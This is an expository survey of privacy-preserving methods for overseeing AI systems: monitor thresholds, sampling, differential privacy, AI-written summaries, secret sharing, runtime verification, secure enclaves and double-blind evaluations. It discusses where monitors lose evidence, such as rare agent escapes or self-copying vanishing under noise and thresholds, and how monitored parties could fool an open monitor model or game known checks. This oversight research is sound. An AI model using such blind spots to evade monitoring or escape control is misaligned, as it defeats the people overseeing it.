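Many monitors score how suspicious each exchange looks and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. A holder that reports only whether there was an alarm reduces each score to one bit. Distributed detection theory, which engineers developed for networks of sensors such as radars, gives a way to calculate the loss.

Suppose the scores of ordinary exchanges follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that some widespread misuse raises the mean by a small amount. The overseer wants to estimate that amount. Fisher information measures how precisely data allow such an estimate, and each full score supplies one unit of it. A bit that shows only whether the score passed a threshold t supplies

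φ(t)² / [Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))]

where φ(t) is the height of the normal curve at t and Φ(t) is the share of ordinary scores below t. With the threshold at zero, φ(t)² is 1/(2π) and the denominator is 1/4, so the bit keeps 2/π of the information, or about 64%. An overseer with only the bits needs about 1.57 times as many reports to reach the same precision. That is a small price for hiding every score.

But a threshold of zero would raise an alarm for half of all ordinary exchanges, and no company would run a monitor that way. At two standard deviations, 2.3% of ordinary exchanges raise an alarm and each bit keeps about 13% of the information. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.13% and 1.5%. A monitor with few false alarms therefore discards nearly all the evidence of a slight, widespread change. It loses much less of the evidence of flagrant misuse, because scores far above the threshold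 still raise an alarm.

Holders can avoid much of this loss by reporting how many scores fall into each of several bands. Four well-placed bands keep about 88% of the information. Holders should also report the threshold and the number of exchanges the monitor checked. Without these, an overseer cannot tell whether a rise in alarms came from more misuse, more traffic or a more sensitive monitor.

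### Samples

A sample keeps all the detail of a few records and drops the rest. It works badly for rare events. If one record in 100,000 shows an agent escaping its test environment, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains at least one such record is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

If one in 100,000 records contains an escape, the overseer needs to examine about 300,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it examines that many and finds none, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 100,000. A service with a billion records could still contain up to 10,000 escapes at that rate.

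Small samples can also lead to wrong conclusions about common events. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two prediction models, one for reoffending by people on parole in the US state of Georgia and one for public health insurance in New York. They measured the difference in outcomes between racial groups with the full audit data, then with less of it. In the parole case, the model put Black people at a slight disadvantage, with a gap of 0.07 on the measure they used. In more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, white people appeared to be at a disadvantage instead. Such reversals were very unlikely when the true gap was large. Reoffending is far more common than an agent escaping, so samples of these sizes can't be assumed to be large enough for finding rare failures.

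Removing fields from the records had less predictable effects. Zaccour and colleagues removed one field after another before the auditor ran the records through the model. Removing unimportant fields made little difference, but removing a single important one could mislead the auditor. A holder that removes fields for privacy may not know which ones the overseer needs to answer its question.

Sampling does the most damage to matching. If two developers each hand over the records of a random 1% of their customers, a customer they share has a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in both samples. Even if they shared 1,000 abusive customers, the overseer would probably find none of them in both samples. The developers can prevent this by using the same rule to choose customers, such as taking everyone whose email address produces a hash ending in certain digits. About ten of the 1,000 would then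 appear in both samples. A holder should also sample whole agent runs rather than single log entries, so that the overseer can see the order of events within each run.

### Minimum group sizes

Many record holders suppress any count below a minimum so that nobody can trace a figure to a few people. Suppose five hosts each recorded three cases of an agent copying itself to an outside server, and each suppresses counts below ten. None of them would publish its count, even though the total is 15. If they added the counts together before applying the same rule, they could publish the total.

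Overseers can learn something from suppressed counts if the holders say what a blank means. If it means "between one and nine", five blanks put the total between five and 45. If a blank can also mean zero, the total might be zero, and overseers cannot tell whether the problem exists.

Readers can sometimes work out a suppressed number from the figures that are reported. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic Insights, a tool that summarises conversations with the company's Claude models. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. But if it reports that 70% of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% medium, and the only other category is high, then exactly one conversation showed high frustration. Anthropic treats recovering such a count as a privacy harm only if it leads to a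 disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organisation.

Requiring a minimum number of accounts in each group is a particular problem for safety work. If one person uses a single account for 5,000 attempts to write malicious software, a summary that follows this rule omits those conversations, even if they form a large group. The rule removes the most concentrated misuse and keeps misuse spread among many people. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, after outside testers linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. This will improve privacy but make rare activities harder to see.

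### Differential privacy

Differential privacy replaces such rules with a mathematical guarantee. It requires the holder to add random noise to an answer, so that the answer would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. A procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two sets of records D and D′ that differ by one record and any set of possible answers S,

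Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect more. With ε = 1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails, and can be zero.

The differential privacy guarantee restricts the overseer as much as a snoop. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether a single escape took place, the escape would appear in just one record, and the overseer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it follows from the definition that the chance of detecting a real escape is at most 2.7 times 5%, or about 14%, however the overseer analyses the answer. Better software cannot raise this limit, because the guarantee is meant to hide whether any one record is present.

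For counts, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. It adds noise x drawn from the distribution

p(x) = (1/2b) e^(−|x|/b), with b = Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one record can change the answer, which is 1 for a simple count. The noise has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √2 · b, or about 1.4 for a simple count when ε = 1.

Suppose five holders have recorded three escapes between them. If someone sums the exact counts and then adds noise once, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4. With no escapes, the published total would be three or more only about 2.5% of the time, so a total of three would be fairly good evidence that an escape had occurred. If each holder adds its own noise before reporting, the standard deviation of the combined noise rises to √5 · 1.4, or about 3.2. The total would then be three or more about 16% of the time with no escapes, so the three real ones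 would be hard to distinguish from noise. Adding the noise only once requires a trusted party or a joint computation to combine the exact counts first.

Larger counts stay much more reliable when noise is added. When Zaccour and colleagues added Laplace noise to the tables in their simulated audits, comparisons between groups stayed reliable with more than 5,000 people even at ε = 0.05, which is strong protection. With 1,000 people, reliable comparisons required an ε of about 0.5. The researchers conclude that noisy totals can give auditors reliable results while protecting individuals. Their evidence is convincing for comparisons between large groups, but the conclusion does not apply to a count as small as three escapes.

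The strength of the protection and the amount of noise needed also depend on what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers single conversations, a customer with 1,000 of them has much weaker protection than the stated ε suggests. If it covers everything from one customer, the noise must be large enough to hide all 1,000, or the holder must limit how much each customer can add to the count. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that estimates such limits from the data when the analyst has not chosen them, aiming for the 83rd percentile of what each device contributes. This is sensible for studying ordinary use, but applied to agents' logs it might set a limit of two dangerous tool calls per agent, and an agent that made 10,000 would count as having made two.

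### Why repeated questions use up a budget

If an overseer could ask the same question 100 times and receive fresh noise each time, averaging the answers would cut the standard deviation from 1.4 to 0.14, and rounding the average would give the exact count. The values of ε add up over questions about the same records, so 100 answers at ε = 1 provide only the very weak guarantee of ε = 100. Holders therefore set a maximum total for ε, called a privacy budget, and refuse further questions once the overseer has reached it.

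A budget of five for June's records allows five questions at ε = 1, or ten at ε = 0.5 with twice as much noise in each answer. This is a problem in an investigation, where each answer tends to raise another question. If an overseer uses the whole budget on routine statistics and later learns of an incident in June, it cannot query the records about that incident.

In Google's system, the software that holds the decryption keys also enforces the budget, which limits how many times data can be used. Cheu and colleagues explain that it records which uploads have already contributed to a result and blocks any result that would exceed the limit. Restarting the service to reset this record would also destroy the keys, and the data could no longer be decrypted.

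An overseer can save privacy budget by asking for one large release instead of many small answers. Once a holder has published a differentially private table, anyone can analyse it without further loss of privacy, because the analysis doesn't use the original records. But the holder has to decide in advance what the table should contain, so the overseer must know its questions before seeing any answers.

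### Summaries written by AI models

Transcripts are text, so companies need to sort them into groups before they can report totals or add noise. They now use AI models to do this. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's system, which the company has since renamed Anthropic Insights. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Software groups similar answers and drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. Another model writes a title and a short description for each remaining group, and a further check removes descriptions that contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

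To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial transcripts on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also uncovered a network of automated accounts using the free version of Claude to produce search-engine spam, misuse that no single transcript would have revealed. Anthropic banned the accounts.

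The 94% figure applies to topics. Judging how a model behaved is harder, and Anthropic warns that its published accuracy figures do not cover such judgements. Its warnings come from a 2026 pilot programme in which research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR designed their own studies, each on a sample of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers received only group descriptions and counts. If a question asks what Claude did wrong, the model that reads the conversations will report a fault in each one, even where there is none, unless the question allows the answer "nothing". The descriptions also tend to exaggerate, so sound but unhedged answers may be described as overconfident.

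Anthropic therefore advises researchers not to use these groups to measure how common a harm is. Two runs over the same data produce different groups, and in its original tests about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their group's description. Roughly 10% of conversations cover several topics but receive only one description, so a user who asks for help with an essay and then for malicious code might appear only under essays. To measure how often something happens, Anthropic recommends fixed categories, which the system counts.

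Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that such mistakes are hard to find when no one can read the underlying conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which are less casual. In Oxford's study, Anthropic removed all the results for one question because it suspected that the wording had misled the model.

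Anthropic's staff also reviewed every group and altered or removed less than 5% of them in each study. They took out descriptions of how users got around Claude's safeguards, but mostly kept descriptions of what the users were trying to do. They told the researchers which groups they had changed and why. Withholding attack instructions from a public dataset is reasonable, but an overseer checking whether the safeguards work needs the removed descriptions more than almost anything else in the data.

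This system protects privacy through instructions to models, minimum sizes and human review, but offers no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that summaries with only this kind of protection can leak private facts about individual users. Outside specialists at Imperial College London examined the pilot data for two weeks at Anthropic's request and could not identify any user. The two results are compatible because the specialists worked from the published data and did not test every way of influencing a summary.

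### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Urania, from Google researchers, adds differential privacy to Clio's approach. It uses a noisy procedure to find the centres of the groups, then adds noise to each group's size and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. For each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A model then writes the group's description from only the most frequent keywords. Liu and colleagues show that the ε of the whole system is the sum of the ε values for these three noisy steps.

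Under this design, an overseer can see a new form of misuse only under words already on the list, which has about 200 entries in two versions of the system. Noise can also make an empty group look big enough to keep. Urania then gives the group random keywords, and a model describes an activity that may never have happened. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) also relies on a public list. Its system assigns each record to items of meaning chosen beforehand and publishes noisy weights for them.

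Google's production system sorts conversations inside secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that even the computer's operator cannot read. A small Gemma model assigns each upload to a category, and only totals with added noise leave the enclave. Cheu and colleagues report that Google has used this system to learn which topics people record with its Recorder app. The model processes one upload at a time and the software then clears its memory, so the model cannot link two uploads that belong to the same scheme, and only the totals could hint at the connection.

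Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, tested how much one can still learn from such summaries. They gave an AI agent only the published output of each of several systems and asked it factual questions about the original conversations. One set of conversations came from WildChat and the other was synthetic. The table shows the share of questions the agent answered correctly at ε = 1.

| System | WildChat | Synthetic conversations |
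|---|---|---|
| Urania | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| One level of categories, fixed in advance | 35.0% | 18.7% |
| One level of categories, found in the data | 45.3% | 26.0% |
| SHIP | 63.0% | 71.3% |

SHIP, the system that Chen and colleagues propose, starts from a list of the analyst's questions. It identifies the attributes they involve, builds up to three levels of categories for each and publishes an artificial table that imitates how the attributes occur together. The comparison with Urania somewhat favours SHIP, because Urania is designed for open-ended exploration rather than a fixed list of questions and because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, their answer key also uses three levels of categories. Still, noise explains little of Urania's poor result on WildChat, since raising ε from 1 to 10, which reduces the noise, improved the result only from 6.0% to 7.0%. Most of the loss must come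 from Urania's format, which never recorded how one attribute relates to another.

The omissions are more worrying than the errors, because an overseer could check a summary's statements, find most of them correct and not suspect that most of the findings were missing. In a test with broader questions on the synthetic conversations, 65.3% of the statements that the agent drew from Urania's output were correct, but they covered only 17.7% of the true findings.

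Rare categories tend to disappear from all these systems, because any category discovered in the data has to be common enough to pass a noisy threshold. SHIP has a model suggest further categories from its general knowledge. This can recover a rare kind of misuse that people already know about, but probably not one that nobody has thought of. When Chen and colleagues used SHIP to find the order in which conversations moved from topic to topic, the published table contained too many short sequences and lost the long ones, even at ε = 10. Ten topics can form 100,000 sequences of five, so almost every long sequence is rare even if each topic in it is common. The same would happen with the steps of an agent's run, which would make it hard to reconstruct incidents from private summaries.

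### The case for summaries and the right to see more

Despite these losses, overseers have good reasons to want summaries. Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, and Tamkin and colleagues add that reading them can distress reviewers. Summaries also leave less data to steal. An overseer that collects every holder's transcripts could also misuse them. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, call this the recursive oversight problem, because someone then has to watch the overseer. Speed is a weaker reason to want summaries, because although software can summarise 100,000 conversations cheaply, testing and review can take months. Anthropic's partnerships began in February 2026, and it published the first results in late August, after several rounds of both.

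Defenders of summaries can reply that an overseer could read the summary first and have a right to demand the transcripts behind any figure that looks wrong. Anthropic's safety staff can use Clio in this way, by marking a group of conversations for further investigation. The outside researchers had no such right. An agreement could give it to a regulator under conditions, such as a written reason for each request and a limit on the number of transcripts.

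## Computing an answer while the records stay with their holders

Summarizing records, sampling them or adding noise to them loses information because each holder does this before anyone combines the records. Holders can instead run a joint computation on their full records and release only the answer, which provides input privacy. For example, the two health agencies could let researchers connect treatments with ages without publishing any patient numbers.

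The cryptographic methods for this are called secure multi-party computation. The parties exchange messages that look random, and from these they can calculate an agreed result but not each other's records. In principle the methods can handle any calculation, but the time needed varies. Adding up counts takes a fraction of a second, while a single answer from a language model working on encrypted text could take more than a day.

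### Adding up secret counts

Suppose three developers want to publish how many times their agents escaped from test environments last month. They counted 4, 0 and 7 escapes, and none wants to reveal its own count. They can use secret sharing, which splits a number into random pieces called shares. The developers agree to calculate modulo 100, which means keeping only the last two digits of any result. Developer A picks two shares at random, 61 and 28. The third must be 15, because 61 + 28 + 15 = 104, which is 4 modulo 100. Developers B and C split their counts in the same way, and each developer sends one share to each of three computers.

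| | Escapes | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 61 | 28 | 15 |
| Developer B | 0 | 33 | 50 | 17 |
| Developer C | 7 | 90 | 12 | 5 |
| Sum modulo 100 | 11 | 84 | 90 | 37 |

Each computer publishes only the sum of its shares. Anyone can then add 84, 90 and 37 to get 211, which is 11 modulo 100, the correct total.

Computers 1 and 2 could not work out Developer A's count even if they pooled their shares of 61 and 28. A missing share of 15 would make the count 4, but 11 would make it 0 and 18 would make it 7. Every possibility is equally likely, so faster computers would not help. All three computers together could recover every count, so the developers have to trust that at least one computer does not reveal its shares. The developers also need a modulus larger than any possible total, because a total of 111 escapes would also appear as 11.

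*Distributed Privacy-Preserving Monitoring* (Karimi, Thejaswini and colleagues, 2026) explains which other calculations work on shares. Each computer can multiply its shares by a known number without contacting the others, so the developers could count serious escapes five times as heavily as minor ones. Multiplying two secret numbers is harder. To allow it, a holder hides each number as the height of a random parabola at zero and gives each computer one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, but the product of two parabolas is a fourth-degree curve, which takes five. Three computers therefore have to exchange further messages to simplify the product. Comparisons, such as whether the total is above 10, require converting the shares to another form.

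Secret sharing also lets holders apply a minimum size or add noise only to the total, without a trusted party to collect the exact counts.

### Finding customers on both lists

Private set intersection lets two developers find out which customers they have both flagged without showing each other the rest of their lists. Exchanging hashes of the customers' email addresses can expose the lists, because the addresses are easy to guess. An employee of one developer could hash millions of addresses from a leaked database and look for the results on the other developer's list. Adding a secret word to every address before hashing would keep outsiders from doing this, but both developers would know the word and could still test guesses.

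The developers need a fingerprint that neither of them can calculate alone. One method relies on the fact that the order in which one raises a number to two powers doesn't matter:

(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ

Suppose Developer A's hashed list contains the numbers 4 and 9, and Developer B's hashed list contains 9 and 13. A chooses 3 as its secret exponent and B chooses 5. They calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

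1. A raises its numbers to the power 3 and sends B the results, 18 and 16.
2. B raises its numbers to the power 5 and sends A the results, 8 and 4.
3. B raises A's 18 and 16 to the power 5 and returns 3 and 6, in the same order.
4. A raises B's 8 and 4 to the power 3 and gets 6 and 18.

The number 6 appears in both final lists. It was second in the list B returned, so A knows that its own second customer, 9, is also on B's list. A cannot test guesses about B's other customer because it doesn't know B's exponent. In practice, the numbers have hundreds of digits, and no known method could find the exponent in a reasonable time.

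If B shuffles the numbers before returning them, A learns how many customers they share but not which ones. That count would be enough to calculate whether two lists of flagged customers overlap more than chance would predict. The method needs no intermediary, but each developer learns the length of the other's list, and both have to follow the steps honestly.

Because it still compares hashes, this method misses customers who register under slightly different names. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes extensions that tolerate such differences in structured records. It also gives an example that these extensions cannot handle, in which one party's list of suspicious bank accounts includes a "shell company routing funds" and another's includes a "front business with pass-through transfers". A person would see the similarity at once,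 but the two descriptions have no words in common.

### Checking the order of events while a system runs

Sequence queries need a computation that remembers earlier events, for instance that a user has withdrawn an agent's permission to make payments. *Privacy-Preserving Runtime Verification* (Henzinger, Karimi and Thejaswini, 2025) presents two protocols for checking rules about such sequences while a system runs. Both protocols express the rule as a state machine, which updates a small memory after every event. For a rule against payments without permission, the memory only has to record whether permission is in force. A withdrawal changes it to "no", a renewal changes it back to "yes", and a payment while it is "no" raises a flag. After each event, the overseer learns whether the flag is up but sees neither the event nor the memory.

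In the open-rule protocol, both sides know the rule. The holder turns it into a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts the circuit using Yao's garbled circuits. For each wire in the circuit, the holder generates two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. An AND gate has two input wires, so it has four input combinations. For each combination, the holder encrypts the correct output label, using the two input labels as keys. The holder then shuffles the four encrypted labels.

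The overseer receives one label for each input wire, so it can open only one of the gate's four encrypted results. That result contains an output label, but the overseer cannot tell whether the label stands for 0 or 1. It uses the label as a key for the next gate and continues until it reaches the flag, the only output whose labels the holder has explained. The labels for the memory carry over to the next event, so the overseer's computer stores the memory but cannot read it.

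The hidden-rule protocol also keeps the rule from the holder. Henzinger and colleagues argue that a known measure can become a target, and mention the English hospital trust in Mid Staffordshire, where financial targets led to the neglect of patients. Similarly, a developer that knew which of its agents' actions an overseer checked could take care over those and neglect others. To hide the rule, the overseer draws up the circuit and disguises its wiring with secret exponents, much as in list matching, so the holder learns only how many gates the circuit has.

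Henzinger and colleagues tested the hidden-rule protocol on a personal computer. One rule required that a building never contain fewer employees of type A than of type B. With ten doors, checking one update took about 19 seconds. Another rule barred a program from locking or unlocking the same lock twice in a row, and with 300 locks an update took about 20 seconds. These times are for the lowest security setting they consider up to industrial standard, and stronger settings take much longer. Twenty seconds would be fast enough for a bank's daily report, but an agent can make several tool calls in that time.

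In March 2026, Karimi and colleagues presented a much faster version based on secret sharing. The holder splits each update among three computers on the overseer's side. The computers calculate the new memory together, keep it in shares and reconstruct only the flag. An update took 0.07 seconds with ten doors, 0.43 seconds with 300 locks and 1.27 seconds with 1,000 locks.

The method is this fast because it relies on the computers' operators not to collude, instead of on heavy cryptography. In the tests, the holder's data stayed secret only if nobody combined the shares from any two of the three computers. A regulator that ran all three could read everything, so a holder should insist that separate organisations run them, such as a regulator, an evaluator and an industry body, though all three would know the rule.

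Private monitoring can also help establish that something did not happen. If the monitor never flags contact with a forbidden server, the overseer knows, without reading the events, that none of the events the holder entered was such a contact. The overseer still doesn't know whether the holder entered every event.

### Sending the question to the records

The simplest way for researchers to run a whole program on a holder's records is to send the program to the holder. PySyft, free software from the non-profit OpenMined, supports this. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how outside researchers used it in 2023 to study the French video platform Dailymotion. The project was part of the Christchurch Call, an alliance of governments, companies and civil society groups formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New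 Zealand.

Researchers wanted to know whether Dailymotion's algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion loaded a secure server with data about its videos and how strongly the algorithm recommended them. It gave the researchers invented data to use while developing their program. They submitted the program with an explanation of their question, and Dailymotion reviewed the program and ran it on the real data. The researchers never saw that data, but they found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. This arrangement spared both sides an extensive legal review.

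Overseers could query a chatbot's logs in the same way, but the arrangement protects the holder much better than the overseer. Dailymotion could read the program and refuse to run it. The researchers had to trust that the data was complete and that Dailymotion ran their program unchanged. Beers and Toner acknowledge that in every use of PySyft up to then, the holder could reject any question, and they suggest that legislation could require companies to cooperate with important research. The arrangement also works with only one holder at a time, so it cannot match one company's transcripts with another's server logs.

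### Secure enclaves and attestation

Several holders can use a secure enclave to run an ordinary program on their combined records. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this protects the records from the company that owns the computer. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. When an enclave starts, the processor also generates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. If the computer's owner took the memory apart, it would find only encrypted data.

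Holders also need to know which program will use their records. They find out through attestation, in which the processor signs a hash of the software in the enclave. Duddu and He write this as

σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce)

The nonce is a random number the holder has just sent, which prevents anyone from reusing an old signature σ. The holder checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. If anyone has changed even one line of the program, the hashes will differ and the holder can refuse to send its records. If the hashes match, the holder encrypts its records so that only the enclave can decrypt them, and sends them.

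A matching hash is reassuring only if the holder knows what the software does. The holder should therefore be able to read the source code, and compiling it should always produce an identical program, so that anyone can confirm the hash. The code also must not allow ways around the protection. If it allowed remote logins, for instance, an administrator could change the program after the attestation.

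Sometimes the parties also want to hide parts of their code from each other. Trask and colleagues allow hidden passages that use only basic operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of these operations can send data out of the enclave, so in theory each party can accept the other's hidden passages without reading them.

With all this in place, the holders still have to trust that the host and the processor's manufacturer won't conspire against them, and that neither the hardware nor the software has a serious flaw, but they don't have to trust each other or the host alone. Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off, although the others would notice.

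### Why evaluators need privacy too

Most of these protections serve companies that want to keep their records from overseers, but overseers have secrets as well. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluations of AI models cannot be fully reliable unless they protect both sides. Let P be the information that a party wants to keep private and R the information that it needs from the other party, with M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when neither of these overlaps is empty:

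P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M

An evaluator may need to know exactly which version of a model it is testing, see what the model was trained on, or use a version without safeguards. The model's owner has commercial or security reasons to withhold all of these. The evaluator also wants to hide its test questions, but the owner needs to know that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The easiest way for the owner to check is to watch the tests, which reveals the questions.

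An evaluator that uses the owner's ordinary online service sends the owner every test question, and the owner could then train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Xu and colleagues (2024), cited by Trask and colleagues, found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of about half of the 31 models they examined. Owners can promise not to store the questions, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may have no way to verify this. Their example is ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose creators kept their most secret questions out of an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and used a "semi-private" set instead. Systems in which the owner approves the evaluator's program have a similar weakness, because the owner sees how the test works.

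Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. Its cars detected the official test from signs such as steering wheel position and behaved differently on the road. An AI developer would not need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

One objection is that the public should be able to scrutinise evaluators too. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an independent body could accredit evaluators, and that only tests on sensitive subjects need strict secrecy. This reply works better for test questions than for methods. The choice of harness alone can change a model's score considerably, and a body that accredits an evaluator in general might not notice a poor choice in one test.

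Another objection is that developers know their models best and could help evaluators test them. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that developers can provide most of this help by giving evaluators more information and better access. They accept that evaluators may then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, because they consider the independence worth it.

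Evaluators have been in a weak position to insist on any of this because developers take part voluntarily and can withdraw. Bucknall and colleagues add that a badly written law requiring evaluations could give evaluators more power than developers and put model security at risk.

### From a public model to a proprietary one

Enclaves can protect the model and the test questions at the same time. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports on a 2024 trial of this by OpenMined, Anthropic and staff of what was then the UK AI Safety Institute. They used an enclave on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an H100, an Nvidia processor for AI. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

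Each side first provided a mock version of its model or data, which a researcher used to write the evaluation program. Both sides then reviewed and approved the program and checked the enclave's attestation. The model and the questions were encrypted and sent to the enclave, the program ran, and the researcher received the results. The enclave then deleted everything and shut down.

With everyone on a call together, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. This suggests that reviewing and approving programs will limit such evaluations more than computing speed will, but the trial used only five rows and a tiny model, so it provides little evidence about speed at full scale. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which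 a developer would want to hide in a real evaluation.

On 27 August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first tests with real secrets. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are proprietary. AVERI, an American AI-auditing research institute, tested it with unpublished questions from AILuminate, a safety test from the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

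Both tests used PySyft in an enclave on Google's cloud, and the test with AVERI ran on a single H100. Google's software loaded the model's weights into the enclave, and AVERI encrypted its questions and decrypted the model's answers for its staff to assess. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but this figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, and they did not measure it in these tests.

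Their technical report also describes three gaps in the protection. The Gemini software contained proprietary parts that the team could not replace with public ones in the time available, so nobody outside Google could inspect all the code that handled the questions. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because the build process includes private signing keys. The evaluators also relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation.

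These gaps matter more because Google was also the host. Enclaves protect their contents from the computer's owner, but here the evaluators needed protection from an owner that also owned the model, wrote part of the secret code and confirmed that the right code was running. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. The tests are the first to show that a large developer will put a commercial model into such a system, but they provide weaker evidence that Google could not have seen the questions than the announcements suggest.

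A double-blind test also leaves only the evaluator with the transcripts. If users later cause an incident with a request that resembles one of the secret questions, the developer cannot look up how its model answered in the test, so the evaluator has to notice the connection.

### A model as the trusted intermediary

An overseer may want to know whether two companies' agents have used the same attack method, when each company has only its own written descriptions. A trusted person could read both sets and answer. Cryptographic methods could in principle let a language model do this without revealing the text to anyone, but Duddu and He report that these methods take hundreds of seconds per token. At 200 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take about 28 hours.

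Duddu and He instead put the model in an enclave, where it processes the text at nearly normal speed. The enclave keeps outsiders from looking in, but the model can still reveal secrets in its answers, especially in response to questions designed to extract them. They therefore train the model to resist such questions, and a second program checks each answer for sensitive information and rewords it where necessary. In their tests, hardly any secrets leaked, and the training reduced the model's performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

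A 2026 prototype called an "auditor in a box" adds a procedure for agreeing on what the model may do. It runs a model in an enclave. The model's weights are open, so both parties can examine it beforehand. They write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the instructions to the model, any other programs and the form of the answer. The enclave's software carries out a plan only if both parties have signed it.

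The prototype's designers suggest using it to monitor customers who don't want an AI developer to keep their data. Contracts under which the developer stores nothing make it hard to detect misuse spread over many harmless-looking requests. The developer would instead store the conversations in encrypted form, and only the enclave would have the key. The developer could then ask whether a customer's requests, taken together, looked like an attempt to build a biological weapon.

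To limit this monitoring, a program in the enclave first checks the developer's question against a published monitoring policy. A question about a customer's political views would fail this check. Another program checks the answer before releasing it and can limit it to a yes or no. The customer no longer has to take the limits of the monitoring on trust, but gives up the assurance that no copy of its conversations exists. Anyone who broke into the enclave or obtained its key could read the conversations.

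Models also make mistakes, so the plan includes an appeal. A customer who believes a flag is wrong can submit further evidence or propose another question that would settle the matter, and the enclave evaluates it. To discourage dishonest customers from trying one excuse after another, the enclave adds every appeal and its outcome to a public list. A harder problem is that customers can study the open model on their own computers until they find text that makes it give a wrong answer, then put that text into their requests. This would be harder to do with a secret model, but the customer would have to trust the model without being able to examine it.

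### Objections and replies

All these methods can calculate correctly from false records. If Developer C had entered 0 instead of 7, the three developers would have published a total of 4, and nobody could have detected the error from the shares. A developer could also add addresses it never flagged to its list, to find out whether another developer had flagged them. Bluemke and colleagues treat input verification, which means checking where information comes from, as a separate task from input privacy. False reports are possible without cryptography too, but secrecy makes them harder to spot because no one reads the records and notices anything odd.

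Digital signatures can prove that a record came from a particular source and that no one has altered it since. They help most when someone other than the record's holder signs it. For example, if a cloud host signed its count of an agent's outgoing connections, the developer could not enter a different number.

Dishonest parties can also enter true records and then depart from the agreed steps. If Computer 2 had announced 85 instead of 90, the total would have been 6. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that their protocols could move to a design in which cheaters risk exposure at every step. If each act of cheating had a 5% chance of being exposed, someone who cheated 100 times would escape detection only about 0.6% of the time. These checks cover only the calculation, so a holder that followed every step with invented records would pass them.

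The answer can reveal a party's input, however well the computation protects it. If Developers A and B shared their counts, they could subtract their 4 and 0 from the total of 11 and find that C had 7 escapes. If C left the group and the others published a new total of 4, anyone could subtract it from 11 and find the same number. No method of joint computation can prevent this, because the information is in the published totals.

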